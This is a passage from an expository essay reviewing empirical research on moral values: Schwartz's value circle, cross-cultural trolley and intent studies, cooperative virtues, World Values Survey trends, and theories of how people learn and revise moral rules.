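The correlations between the ratings also do little to settle whether harm is the only root of moral judgment. Across the 226 people, wrongness had a correlation of 0.81 with harmfulness and 0.83 with impurity, and harmfulness and impurity had a correlation of 0.78. We can calculate from these figures that the correlation between harmfulness and wrongness falls to about 0.47 among people who gave the same impurity rating. The correlation between impurity and wrongness falls to about 0.54 among people who gave the same harmfulness rating, so each rating helps predict wrongness even when the other is known. If harm were the only root, and the ratings measured it perfectly, impurity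 should have added nothing. But the researchers had explained "impure" to participants as involving sinfulness, indecency or dirtiness, and a sinful act is wrong almost by definition. Some participants may also have given higher ratings than others on every scale, which would raise all three correlations.

### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz studies what people want in life as well as what they condemn. He and Wolfgang Bilsky started from an older survey by Milton Rokeach. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* reports that people taking that survey ranked two lists of 18 values. Schwartz's own theory arranges ten values in a circle, in this order: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence, tradition, conformity and security, which is next to power. He later divided the ten into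 19 narrower values.

In one of his questionnaires, people rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives. In another, they read short descriptions of a person and rate their similarity to that person from 1 to 6. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives the example of a woman who thinks it is important to care for nature.

Researchers turn the answers into a circle by multidimensional scaling, in which a computer draws a map that puts values with high correlations close together and values with low correlations far apart. Stress measures how badly the map distorts the data, with 0 meaning no distortion. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, analysed a survey of 54,673 people in 29 European countries, after subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings. Stress was 0.039 when the computer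 could put the values anywhere on the map and 0.045 when it had to put them on a perfect circle. The circle therefore describes the correlations almost as well as any flat map could.

The claim that opposite values conflict needs more care. Before Borg and Bardi subtracted the averages, 44 of the 45 pairs of values had positive correlations, and the lowest correlation was −0.04. People who cared more about one value generally cared at least as much about the others. Subtracting the averages makes some negative correlations inevitable, because each person's ten ratings then add up to zero. If all ten values vary equally, with variance σ², and r is the average correlation between them, the variance of their sum is

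10σ² + 90rσ² = 0, so r = −1/9 ≈ −0.11

The subtraction doesn't determine which values end up opposite each other, so the order of the circle is a real finding. But the conflict between opposing values is mostly about priorities. Someone who ranks power near the top tends to rank universalism lower, though they may still care about it a good deal.

Borg and Bardi think a person's average rating reflects more than a habit of choosing high numbers, because people with higher averages were also somewhat more likely to feel a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22).

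Bardi, Lee and colleagues explain in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (2009) that opposite values conflict in the actions they lead to, not in their meanings. A person can value both freedom and obedience without contradiction, but an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable has to act on one at the expense of the other. Bernard Williams described clashes between obligations in much the same way.

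### Looking for the circle in individuals

The maps so far contain only values, and a pattern in the correlations of thousands of people might not describe any one of them. Borg and Bardi, working with Schwartz, therefore used a method called unfolding, which puts people and values on the same map. It converts each rating into a distance:

distance = 6 − rating

On a map that shows both people and values, someone who gives benevolence the highest rating, 6, should be at the same point as benevolence, and someone who gives it a 1 should be five units away. A person close to one side of the circle of values can't also be close to the other side. No single map would fit everyone if each person's values formed a different pattern.

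The three researchers found the circle in five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran after subtracting each person's average rating from their answers. Borg and Bardi then found it again in the original ratings, though they needed a third dimension, which mostly represented how high a person's ratings were overall. In a sample of 69 British students, the three-dimensional map had a Stress of 0.137, which they consider a good fit, so three numbers per person summarized the ten ratings fairly well. *Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* reports that unfolding the answers of 2,672 Swiss and British people gave the same circular pattern.

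The evidence for Schwartz's theory is that the values keep appearing around the circle in roughly the order he predicted. A circle by itself proves little. Borg and Bardi point out that if researchers subtract the ratings from a very large number instead of 6, all the distances become nearly equal. Any set of ratings then fits almost perfectly, with the values in a circle and all the respondents in the middle.

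Unfolding shows how people's priorities are arranged at one moment, but not whether one value affects another. Bardi and colleagues followed people over time in four studies, the first with 811 high school students in Germany and neighbouring countries. When one value became more important to someone, adjacent values tended to become slightly more important and opposite values less important. But a single event could have caused all these changes, as when a new job makes someone care more about both achievement and power.

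An experiment by Gregory Maio and colleagues, which Bardi and colleagues describe, avoids this problem. In a laboratory, the researchers changed how important one value was to participants. On average, similar values then moved in the same direction and opposite values moved in the other. Subtracting averages couldn't have produced this whole pattern, because raising one value would then have lowered all the others, including the similar ones. This is the best evidence here that a person's values are connected, although people might shift their priorities this way without reasoning from one value to the next.

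Some people's values fit the circle better than others'. *Value incoherence precedes value change* reports that in childhood and adolescence, a poor fit tends to come before a change in values.

### What someone could derive if each account were true

Ana thinks nobody should eat dog. If the harm-based theory is true, more of her verdicts could be derived than under any other theory, because a researcher who knew what she believed about harm could derive her views on dogs, wallets and sick parents from one principle. But Ana may eat pork, and pigs suffer too. The researcher would have to find that she believes eating dogs does more harm than eating pigs, and that she doesn't believe this merely because she objects to eating dogs. If she did, her objection would explain her belief about harm, so the belief couldn't be used to derive the objection.

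Moral foundations theory would establish less. Its six scores help to predict a much larger number of judgments. For example, someone who knew that Ana cared a great deal about purity could expect her to object to several kinds of food and sex. But her purity score would be little help in predicting whether she favours equal pay. The six scores also don't determine which animals her culture treats as unclean, or what she would do if her family were starving and purity conflicted with care. A pluralist like Ross would expect these limits.

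Schwartz's theory has the clearest evidence of a pattern within individuals, but it would establish the least about particular judgments. If Ana ranks tradition first, we can guess that she ranks conformity high and stimulation low. We still can't derive her verdict on eating dog, because family traditions differ on whether it is acceptable.

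## Comparisons across cultures and social groups

If Ana had grown up in a place where people eat dog, she would probably see nothing wrong with it. Researchers can't raise the same child in two cultures to find out how contingent a value is, but they can compare people who grew up in different places. We learn less about derivability from these comparisons, because two people with opposite values could each have an orderly system.

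### The trolley in 42 countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 website visitors. Each visitor judged the lever case, the footbridge case and the loop case, where pulling a lever saves the five only because a man's body stops the trolley. In the average country, 81 percent would sacrifice one person in the lever case, 72 percent in the loop case and 51 percent in the footbridge case. The order was the same in every country. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a similar result from Bence Bago and colleagues, whose participants in all 45 countries were more willing to divert the trolley than to push the man.

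Greene's model and a principle against using someone as a means both predict that people will object most to pushing. The loop case helps to separate the two, because the man is used as a means but nobody pushes him. If no other difference matters, using a man as a means accounts for 9 points of the 30-point gap between the lever and the footbridge, and the push accounts for the other 21. The 9-point difference was much the same everywhere, while the 21-point difference varied from country to country. So the objection to using someone as a means, which looks more like a principle, may depend less on culture than the aversion to pushing does. The division is rough, because many people find it hard to say whether the death in the loop case is a means or a side effect.

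Approval also varied a good deal. Americans were much more willing to sacrifice someone than people in China or Japan were. In the 23 countries with the relevant data, approval of pulling the lever correlated at 0.67 with relational mobility, which is how easily people can form new relationships. Awad and colleagues suggest that people distrust anyone who would sacrifice one person for five, and that losing a friend's trust does more harm where new friends are hard to find. If so, people in such places might come to find the sacrifice unthinkable, or they might approve of it but not say so.

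About a third of the visitors were young, college-educated men, which may be why a slight majority approved of a push that most people in other studies condemn. Internet users in 42 countries may resemble each other more than they resemble their neighbours. But people in remote places don't all differ from these users in the same direction. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, villagers in the Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to sacrifice one person for several, while *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among a farming population in Nicaragua.

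Awad and colleagues think the shared order of the cases comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they give no evidence for this. Nearly every society teaches children not to shove people, so a common upbringing could produce the same order.

The Moral Machine, an online game, asked players whom a self-driving car should spare if its brakes fail. The results published in 2018 covered about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Players generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

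### Seven cooperative virtues

Dilemmas about trolleys and cars cover little of what people value. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for a wider set of shared values in anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies. They theorize that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. To identify these problems, they use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

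Returning favours is one such solution. Suppose Ana and a neighbour can help each other at every harvest. Helping costs a day's work and saves the other person three days. If both help, each gains two days. Someone who accepts help and gives none gains three, but the neighbour never helps them again. If w is the chance that there will be another harvest together, someone who always helps can expect to gain

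2 + 2w + 2w² + … = 2/(1 − w)

This is at least 3 if w is at least 1/3. Neighbours who are likely to meet again therefore do better by returning favours, and Curry and colleagues expect people to regard this as morally good wherever such exchanges occur. They derive six other virtues from other problems. The table gives the number of societies in which they found evidence of approval:

| Problem | Virtue | Societies (of 60) |
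|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources with relatives | Helping family | 47 |
| Coordinating with other people | Helping the group | 44 |
| Exchanging favours when some people cheat | Returning favours | 43 |
| Settling a conflict by showing strength | Bravery | 32 |
| Settling a conflict by giving way | Respect for superiors | 35 |
| Dividing a disputed resource | Fairness | 9 |
| Deciding who keeps a resource | Respect for property | 54 |

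The researchers read 3,460 paragraphs and found 962 judgements of these kinds of behaviour, all but one of them favourable. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of powerful people. According to seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk valued respect for property.

The gaps in the table don't show that the other societies lacked these virtues. Societies described in more paragraphs also had more of the seven recorded, so in many cases the anthropologist probably left the others out. But the method also made approval easy to find, because a mere mention of "property rights" counted as approval, and words like "bravery" and "fairness" already express praise.

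The agreement is also very general. Societies differed in who could own what, including whether people could own other people. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before the group and others did the reverse, though they couldn't measure this. Their seven virtues therefore resemble Ross's prima facie duties, in that people everywhere may recognize much the same list but weigh the items differently.

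The psychologist Paul Bloom points out in a published comment that the theory explains why the seven virtues exist, not how anyone reaches a judgment. People who judged every act by whether it promoted cooperation could derive all seven from that one principle. But evolution and custom could have solved each problem separately, leaving people with seven values and no idea that they have anything in common. Only a theorist could then derive the values from one another. Bloom also doubts that cooperation covers all of morality. People everywhere care what happens to a loved one's corpse, and someone who is outraged that a man had sex with a pig is unlikely to be objecting that he cooperates badly.

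### Intent in ten societies

Excusing accidents looks like a good candidate for a universal principle. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea with 322 people from eight small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers, and from Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. Participants read about someone who hit a person, poisoned a well, took another person's bag or ate forbidden food. The stories varied in whether the person acted deliberately or by accident, or had a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it.

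Overall, the odds of a judgment one point harsher on a five-point scale were 5 times as high when there was intent or a motive. They were 20 times as high for theft and 7 times as high for poisoning, but only 1.5 times as high for the forbidden food, an increase that could be due to chance. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba, who herd cattle in Namibia, or on the Fijian island of Yasawa, where custom discourages people from speculating about each other's reasons.

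With only about 32 people per society, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. If the effect of intent follows a bell curve across societies, we can estimate from their statistical model that intent would multiply the odds by about 2 to 14 in 95 percent of societies like these. Ten societies are too few for a precise estimate, but intent usually appears to matter, and its weight appears to vary widely.

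In a second set of stories, a man hit someone for different reasons. In every society, including on Yasawa, people largely excused him if he was defending himself, or if the other man was blocking his way to a bucket he needed to put out a fire. So people on Yasawa don't ignore reasons altogether. But they didn't excuse a man who was insane or who wrongly thought he was breaking up a fight, while people in Los Angeles largely did. No society excused a man for believing, against the view of his community, that it is good to hit weak people to toughen them up.

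*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) uses the same data to argue that people everywhere consider intentions in some situations and disregard them in others, so no society simply cares less about intentions. Americans, for example, tend to disregard intent when someone breaks a speed limit. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) reports that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. Yet the same people distinguish between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and breaking it on purpose.

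Culture and context seem to matter about equally in how much weight people give intent. In the model Barrett and Saxe discuss, the effect of intent had a variance of 0.26 between societies and 0.25 between kinds of act. They emphasize instead that societies differed about twice as much in how harshly they judged each kind of act as in how much weight they gave intent. But that comparison doesn't show what changes the weight of intent, because someone can judge theft harshly whether or not it was deliberate.

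### Kinship and moral outlook

Barrett and Saxe also describe a reanalysis in which Curtin and colleagues found that people in societies with tighter kinship ties were less ready to excuse accidents and mistakes. Other researchers connect kinship with a broader set of values. In 2019 Jonathan Schulz, Joseph Henrich and colleagues argued that the medieval Western Church broke up extended families by forbidding marriage between cousins. They found that populations with a longer history under that Church are now more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of strangers. That same year, the economist Benjamin Enke reported that people whose ancestors lived in tight kin groups give more weight to loyalty within their community and less to rules that treat everyone alike.

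If these historical explanations are right, a marriage rule from a thousand years ago still affects how people think they should treat strangers. Values would then depend heavily on historical accident, but they would still fit together, because loyalty, conformity and distrust of outsiders all suit life among relatives. A common origin doesn't show that anyone derives one of these values from another, however. Societies with tight kinship also differ from others in many ways besides kinship, so researchers can't be sure which difference explains their values.

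### National values since 1981

Most comparisons cover a single point in time, but the World Values Survey has asked people in many countries the same questions since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers to 40 of these questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries and measured how far apart the countries' average answers were. The averages moved apart over time on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience.

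Australia and Pakistan show how large the changes could be:

| | First survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Australians who thought obedience important in children | 39% | 18% |
| Pakistanis who thought obedience important in children | 32% | 49% |
| Australians' average rating of divorce (0 = never justifiable, 1 = always) | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Pakistanis' average rating of divorce | 0.10 | 0.15 |

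Forty years is too short for evolution to have changed either population much, so these differences must come mostly from culture and circumstances. Wealth explains only part of them. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On the same scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

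The divergence has slowed. The values of 33 countries with data from three decades grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not between the 2000s and the 2010s. Countries near each other have also become more alike in their values.

The values that diverged most included attitudes to homosexuality, divorce, euthanasia, suicide and abortion, which all involve an individual's freedom to depart from what the group expects. We would expect this pattern if people derived these attitudes from a general view about freedom. But a change in religion, law or schooling could also have influenced each attitude separately, and national averages can't distinguish these explanations.

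### Whether questionnaires measure the same thing everywhere

When researchers compare national averages, they assume that people in different countries use the questions in the same way. We can see what this requires by adding a baseline to the equation for factor analysis:

x = τ + λf + e

As before, f is the strength of the underlying value and λ is the loading. The baseline τ is the average answer of people for whom f is 0. Suppose people in two countries care equally about purity, so that f averages 0 in both, and λ is 0.8. The baseline is 3.0 in one country but 3.6 in the other, because people there think it polite to agree. The average answers will then also be 3.0 and 3.6. A researcher who assumed equal baselines would wrongly conclude that people in the second country care more about purity by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 standard deviations.

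The researcher can therefore say that a questionnaire measures the same values in both countries only if the same statements belong together in each. Comparing how strongly those values are related to other attitudes also requires equal loadings, and comparing averages requires both equal loadings and equal baselines.

In a 2019 study, Burak Doğruyol, Sinan Alper and Onurcan Yilmaz tested a short version of the first moral foundations questionnaire in 30 societies. They found the same five foundations in Western and non-Western samples, but the loadings, which measure how strongly each answer is tied to its foundation, differed. In a 2008 study, Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Shalom Schwartz tested a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire in 20 European countries. After they merged some neighbouring values, the loadings were similar enough to compare, but the baselines weren't, so people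 who held a value equally strongly could still give different answers in different countries. Both questionnaires therefore seem to measure roughly the same kinds of values in different countries, but we shouldn't trust them to show which country cares most about loyalty or tradition.

Changes within a country are easier to interpret. If Australians answer in the same way in both surveys, τ is the same in each and cancels when we subtract one average from the other. The fall in support for obedience is therefore better evidence than any single comparison between Australians and Pakistanis.

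### Knobe's dispute with Stich and Machery

Philosophers who run experiments disagree about whether studies comparing groups mainly show similarity or difference. Knobe's *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019) cites 30 studies, with 12,696 participants in total, in which an unexpected pattern from one group also appeared in others. In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (2021), Stich and Machery accuse Knobe of cherry-picking and compile a much longer list of studies that found differences. Downes's *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences* quotes their count of 90 studies with more than 75,000 participants.

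Knobe objects that many of these studies compare people with different personalities or styles of thinking, not different cultures, ages or genders. Knobe, in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, also argues that a single study can show both a difference and a striking similarity. Three examples show how each side can use the same research:

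| Subject | What was similar | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley cases in the United States, Russia and China | People in all three countries approved of the lever more than the loop | Chinese participants approved less of sacrificing someone in every case |
| Whether a person who is right by luck has knowledge | Chinese and Korean participants, like Americans, more readily said so when the result was harmful | In one version, about a mayor and an onlooker, only the Chinese participants didn't show this pattern |
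| Whether moral statements are objectively true | People in different cultures gave a similar pattern of answers | Answers varied with age |

Counting studies cannot settle the dispute, because for most purposes the size of a difference matters more than whether there is one. With 1,000 people in each of two countries, a gap of 4 or 5 percentage points is enough to be statistically significant, so a long list of significant differences may contain many small ones. Knobe's method can instead miss large differences, since an effect can be much weaker in a second country and still count as the same pattern.

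Knobe is more convincing about patterns than about levels, and about knowledge than about morality. He suggests that culture may have more influence on moral and religious intuitions, because parents often talk to children about right and wrong but hardly ever tell them what to think about lucky guesses. If that is right, much of his best evidence concerns intuitions that depend less on culture than most values do.

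### Infants and helpers

Knobe thinks the shared patterns may be innate, partly because young children show them. In one study he describes, four-year-olds heard about Andy, who brings home a frog without caring how his friend will feel. They were more likely to say he affected her feelings intentionally if the frog upset her than if it made her happy. But four-year-olds have already heard a lot about blame, so researchers have also tested infants.

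In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden character trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered these two, 26 of 28 infants chose the helper. The ManyBabies project repeated the experiment with 567 infants aged about five to ten months in 37 laboratories. Only 49 percent chose the helper, as expected by chance. For comparison, some infants saw the characters push a lifeless object, and 56 percent of these chose the one that pushed it up, which could also be due to chance.

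The new experiment used animated videos instead of a live show, and some infants may not have understood them. But its sample was much larger, so the original result is a poor basis for claiming that people favour helpers before culture has much influence on them. The preference could still be innate, since innate tendencies can appear later in childhood. The experiment also didn't test infants' reactions to hitting, which Bloom thinks may be at the core of morality.

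### What agreement and disagreement can show

People can agree across cultures without having reasoned their way to the same view. They may have inherited the same emotional reactions, faced the same problems or copied their neighbours. They also share tendencies that are hard to defend as principles. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people condemn a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities approve of it. Most people wouldn't accept a rule that excused theft because it happened far away. Knobe (2020), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, adds that people in different groups tend to feel the same tensions between their intuitions. People may therefore share some inconsistencies as well as some values.

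Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because people can apply the same principle to different facts. If incest ruins the harvest, as people in Madagascar told Astuti and Bloch, then a couple who commit it endanger everyone, whether or not they know they are related. An American who thinks Julie and Mark put their family at risk reasons in much the same way. People may likewise be lenient towards pedestrians who cross illegally because they live where hardly anyone enforces traffic rules.

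Defenders of the structure view can explain many differences like this, but they have to choose the facts carefully. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may consider it reckless to put anything into a well, so they blame even someone who thought the substance was harmless. This is plausible, but scarce water can't explain why societies differed about three times as much over the effect of intent in the theft story, which was about taking a bag. Perhaps people with few possessions expect everyone to recognize their own bag. But an explanation that needs a new fact for each story is weak evidence of a shared principle unless someone can use it to predict judgments in new stories.

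## Studies of how people learn and revise values

Children who are told whether a few actions are right or wrong soon judge actions nobody has told them about. Psychologists disagree about whether children learn rules, are born with them or do something simpler. They also disagree about how readily people change their values when someone gives them a reason to.

### Moral grammar and statistical learning

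Parents rarely spell out the limits of a rule. When they correct young children, they mostly say things like "no!" and "don't!" (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023, *Rational learners and parochial norms*). Yet three-year-olds already have a subtle understanding of rules, and adults distinguish harm done as a means from harm done as a side effect, though hardly anyone has taught them to. The legal scholar John Mikhail concludes that people are born with a moral grammar, much as Noam Chomsky argued for language. In Mikhail's theory, people unconsciously analyse an act into intentions, means and side effects, then apply rules to the result. If he is right, many moral judgments follow from a few rules that people can't state.

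The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks children can learn these distinctions from experience. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, which he wrote with Kumar and other colleagues, uses the size principle from theories of how children learn words. Under this principle, when several hypotheses fit the examples, the narrowest is the most probable, and each further example that fits strengthens it.

Partington and colleagues tested how 480 adults infer who a rule applies to. In one version of the experiment, an island has 20 Glerks and 80 Hibbles, and 7 of the Glerks and 28 of the Hibbles wear ribbons. A video picks out four Glerks with ribbons and describes each as breaking a rule. The rule could forbid ribbons for Glerks only or for everyone.

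Suppose the video picks rule-breakers at random. Under the narrow rule there are 7 of them, so each pick has a 1/7 chance of landing on a given Glerk. Under the wide rule there are 35, and the chance is 1/35. If the four picks are independent, the evidence favours the narrow rule by

(1/7)⁴ ÷ (1/35)⁴ = 5⁴ = 625 to 1

Someone who thought the two rules equally likely beforehand should now give the wide rule a probability of 1/626, or about 0.2 percent. If the rule-breakers came from a group that made up 80 percent of the island, the evidence would favour the narrow rule by only 1.25⁴, or about 2.4 to 1. Participants moved in the right direction, but not nearly as far:

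| Size of the group shown breaking the rule | Calculated probability that the rule covers the other group too | How often participants applied it to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of islanders | 0.2% | 28% |
| 50% of islanders | 6% | 39% |
| 80% of islanders | 29% | 48% |

Partington and colleagues suggest that people may be biased towards rules that cover everyone. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the last column reflects how probable people found the wide rule, they would have needed to favour it by about 240 to 1 before seeing the examples in the first row, but by only about 2 to 1 in the third. People may also not have regarded the four examples as random. Children of seven and eight also responded to group sizes, while five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone.

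Nichols explains other moral distinctions in the same way. A child's own broken promises are a small part of all broken promises. If adults object only to those, the child should infer a rule against breaking promises, not a duty to stop others from breaking theirs. But people draw this kind of conclusion from less evidence than the size principle requires. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that a single example of someone causing an outcome on purpose was enough for participants to infer that the rule didn't forbid letting it happen. They suggest that people have learned from earlier rules what rules are usually like. People also learn from what a teacher leaves out. In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), participants who learned only prohibitions assumed that everything else was allowed, and those who learned only permissions assumed that everything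 else was forbidden.

Mikhail and Nichols both think people have rules that apply to new cases. But if Nichols is right, those rules are much more contingent. Partington and colleagues mention an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. A Mbuti child could have inferred this rule by faultless reasoning. May (2023) points out in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* that the child's evidence is mainly what parents and society treat as a violation, which isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. Rules inferred from separate sets of examples also don't have to form a system.

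Kleiman-Weiner (2017) describes a kind of learning that would give people's values a rational structure. In this model, a learner watches how people treat one another and infers how much weight they give to a few abstract principles about whose interests count. A girl who sees her mother give up a free evening for a cousin could then predict what her mother would do with money, or for a stranger. Values that people learned this way could largely be derived from those principles. The model shows how someone could learn a moral theory from little evidence, but not that children do.

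### Moral judgment as learned categorization

*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people learn to sort acts into right and wrong through repetition, until the sorting becomes automatic. Frequent travelers learn what to pack and what to leave at home in the same way, without following a rule. Someone who keeps classifying hitting and kicking as wrong may merge them into a category of harming people, which may later merge with harming animals into a general category of inflicting harm. McHugh and colleagues think such broad categories may be what we call values. These categories look like principles, but people form them by sorting cases and needn't have used them to do the sorting.

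This theory explains moral dumbfounding well, since people rarely discuss why taboo acts are wrong. McHugh and colleagues note that people have similar trouble explaining why an imaginary creature is or isn't a cat.

The theory is a version of the accident view that also explains why values can look orderly. But it is hard to test, because McHugh and colleagues expect the sorting to vary with people's goals and circumstances, and almost any pattern of judgments would fit that. Sorting can also differ very little from applying a rule. Someone who condemns a new weapon because it belongs with other ways of inflicting harm does much the same as someone who applies a principle against harm. The two accounts differ more clearly when people's verdict on an unfamiliar act depends on something other than its resemblance to acts they know.

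### What if everyone felt free to do it?

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) describes twenty people fishing on a lake when a new hook goes on sale that catches far more fish. No harm follows if fewer than three of them use it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook, and he knows that nobody else will.

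In one version, the others don't want more fish. In the other, they would all like to use the hook but have decided not to because they worry about the lake. John's act has the same consequences in both versions, yet 76 percent of participants found it acceptable in the first and only 44 percent in the second.

Levine and colleagues explain the difference by universalization, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. They don't mean that everyone would actually do it. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but everyone is already free to become one and few people want to. Their model gives the probability that someone finds the act acceptable as

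P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here n is the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to, and U(n) measures how well things would go for everyone if they did. τ measures how much the outcome matters to the person judging, and β is a general leaning against the act. For example, if U is 0 when the fish survive and −1 when they die out, with τ = 3 and β = −1, then P is 73 percent when few people are interested and 12 percent when many are.

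Participants might instead have inferred from the others' restraint that using the hook was against local custom. A second experiment therefore kept that restraint constant. In every version, the others would all have liked to use the hook but were committed to traditional fishing. Only 51 percent of participants found John's use of the hook acceptable when too many hooks would destroy the fish, compared with 93 percent when no number of hooks could.

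In a third experiment, John ran a tour boat and wanted to use a new motor oil that could harm the fishing but not his own business. People still judged him more harshly when many others were interested in using the oil. They were therefore considering everyone at the lake rather than asking whether John would defeat his own purpose, which is the test some readings of Immanuel Kant's ethics would suggest.

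But most people don't seem to judge this way. When participants considered six different numbers of interested people, 55 percent always found John's act acceptable, 18 percent never did, and 27 percent changed their verdict, mostly at the point where the fish would start to die. The researchers had excluded half of the original 700 participants for failing questions about the story. Among 180 children aged 4 to 11 who judged two similar stories, 26 changed their answer in the expected direction and 11 in the opposite one.

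For the people who do universalize, this is good evidence of derivability. They had probably never considered the hook, no existing rule covered it, and their verdicts followed from a general idea and the number of people and fish. But in another of the experiments, people chose "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a good explanation for most wrongs like overfishing, while for wrongs like hitting someone they preferred to cite the harm. Universalization therefore looks like one principle among several.

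### Shortcuts to a fair agreement

Imagining a world where everyone feels free to break a rule can be very hard. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, asked people to judge characters who leave a queue for water. *How do People Universalize?* points out that in a world without the queue, each person would have to plan while anticipating everyone else's plans, so people presumably simplify when they imagine it.

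Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, build a theory of morality on such simplifications. Ideally, people with conflicting interests would meet and bargain until they reached an agreement that left everyone better off. The theory uses a solution by the mathematician John Nash, in which two rational bargainers choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. Suppose they have ten tokens to share, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. If the first gets x tokens, the product is

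x × 2(10 − x)

It is largest when x = 5, which gives them $5 and $10. Giving the second person everything would create more total value, $20 instead of $15, but the first person would never agree to it.

People don't have time to bargain over every decision, so they take shortcuts. They imagine what the others would accept, copy an earlier agreement, or settle on general standards. Housemates might agree that whoever cooks doesn't wash up, so that they don't have to negotiate after every meal. In this theory, rules about acts and calculations of welfare are both ways to approximate a fair agreement with less effort. When circumstances change, people can renegotiate the rule.

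If this is true, many judgments have a single source, including two kinds that Greene's dual-process model treats as competing. *Resource-rational moral judgment* supports part of the theory by showing that people put more effort into reasoning about a dilemma when the stakes are higher. But *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) objects that the method people use depends on more than their capacity to reason, and that the methods may not form the hierarchy the theory describes. Levine and colleagues also exclude much from their theory, including why people condemn Julie and Mark and why parents feel a duty to their own children. The theory also predicts that a desperate worker's agreement to a miserable wage is fair, but many people think it isn't.

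Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby (2019) argue in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition* that people evolved separate rules for different relationships, so no single principle is likely to systematize moral intuitions. For example, people share food widely when hunting depends on luck, but not when it depends on effort. This fits equally well with the rival theory that moral rules reflect the agreements people would reach by bargaining, since hunters would probably agree to insure one another against bad luck but not against laziness. To decide between the theories, researchers would need cases in which the agreement people would reach differs from the behaviour that would have helped their ancestors.

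### One counterexample

*A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) examined how people respond to a case that conflicts with a general principle they hold. It started from the finding that most people agree one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Some participants judged Foot's case of a surgeon who can save five patients by killing one. Nearly everyone rejects the killing. A control group judged other stories. All participants then used an unnumbered slider to rate their agreement with the principle and several unrelated statements.

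Of the 195 participants, 67 rated the principle again about six hours later. Among these 67, people who had read about the surgeon agreed with the principle less than the control group did, both immediately (d = 0.79) and after the delay (d = 0.59). A d of 0.59 means that the average person in the control group agreed more strongly than about 72 percent of those who had read about the surgeon. A passing emotion or a wish to please the experimenter would probably have worn off within six hours.

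The pressure on these participants to change came from their own verdict, not from anyone trying to persuade them. Horne and colleagues suggest that people who resist outside evidence may revise their beliefs when those beliefs conflict with each other. But the participants may have changed less than it seems. Perhaps those who agreed to "whatever means necessary" were thinking of lifeboats and fire engines, and reading about the surgeon reminded them that the words cover other acts too. In that case, they reinterpreted the sentence without changing their values.

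Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell argued in 2016 that moral judgments, principles and beliefs about the facts all shift to fit one another. Holyoak and Dan Simon had earlier studied this by asking people to judge an invented libel case about a message on an internet bulletin board. Participants first rated the arguments separately, such as whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone. By the time they reached a verdict, they found the arguments for their side more convincing than before and those for the other side less so, although the arguments had little to do with each other. Their beliefs had become more consistent without any new information about bulletin boards.

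### Arguments, exercises and classes

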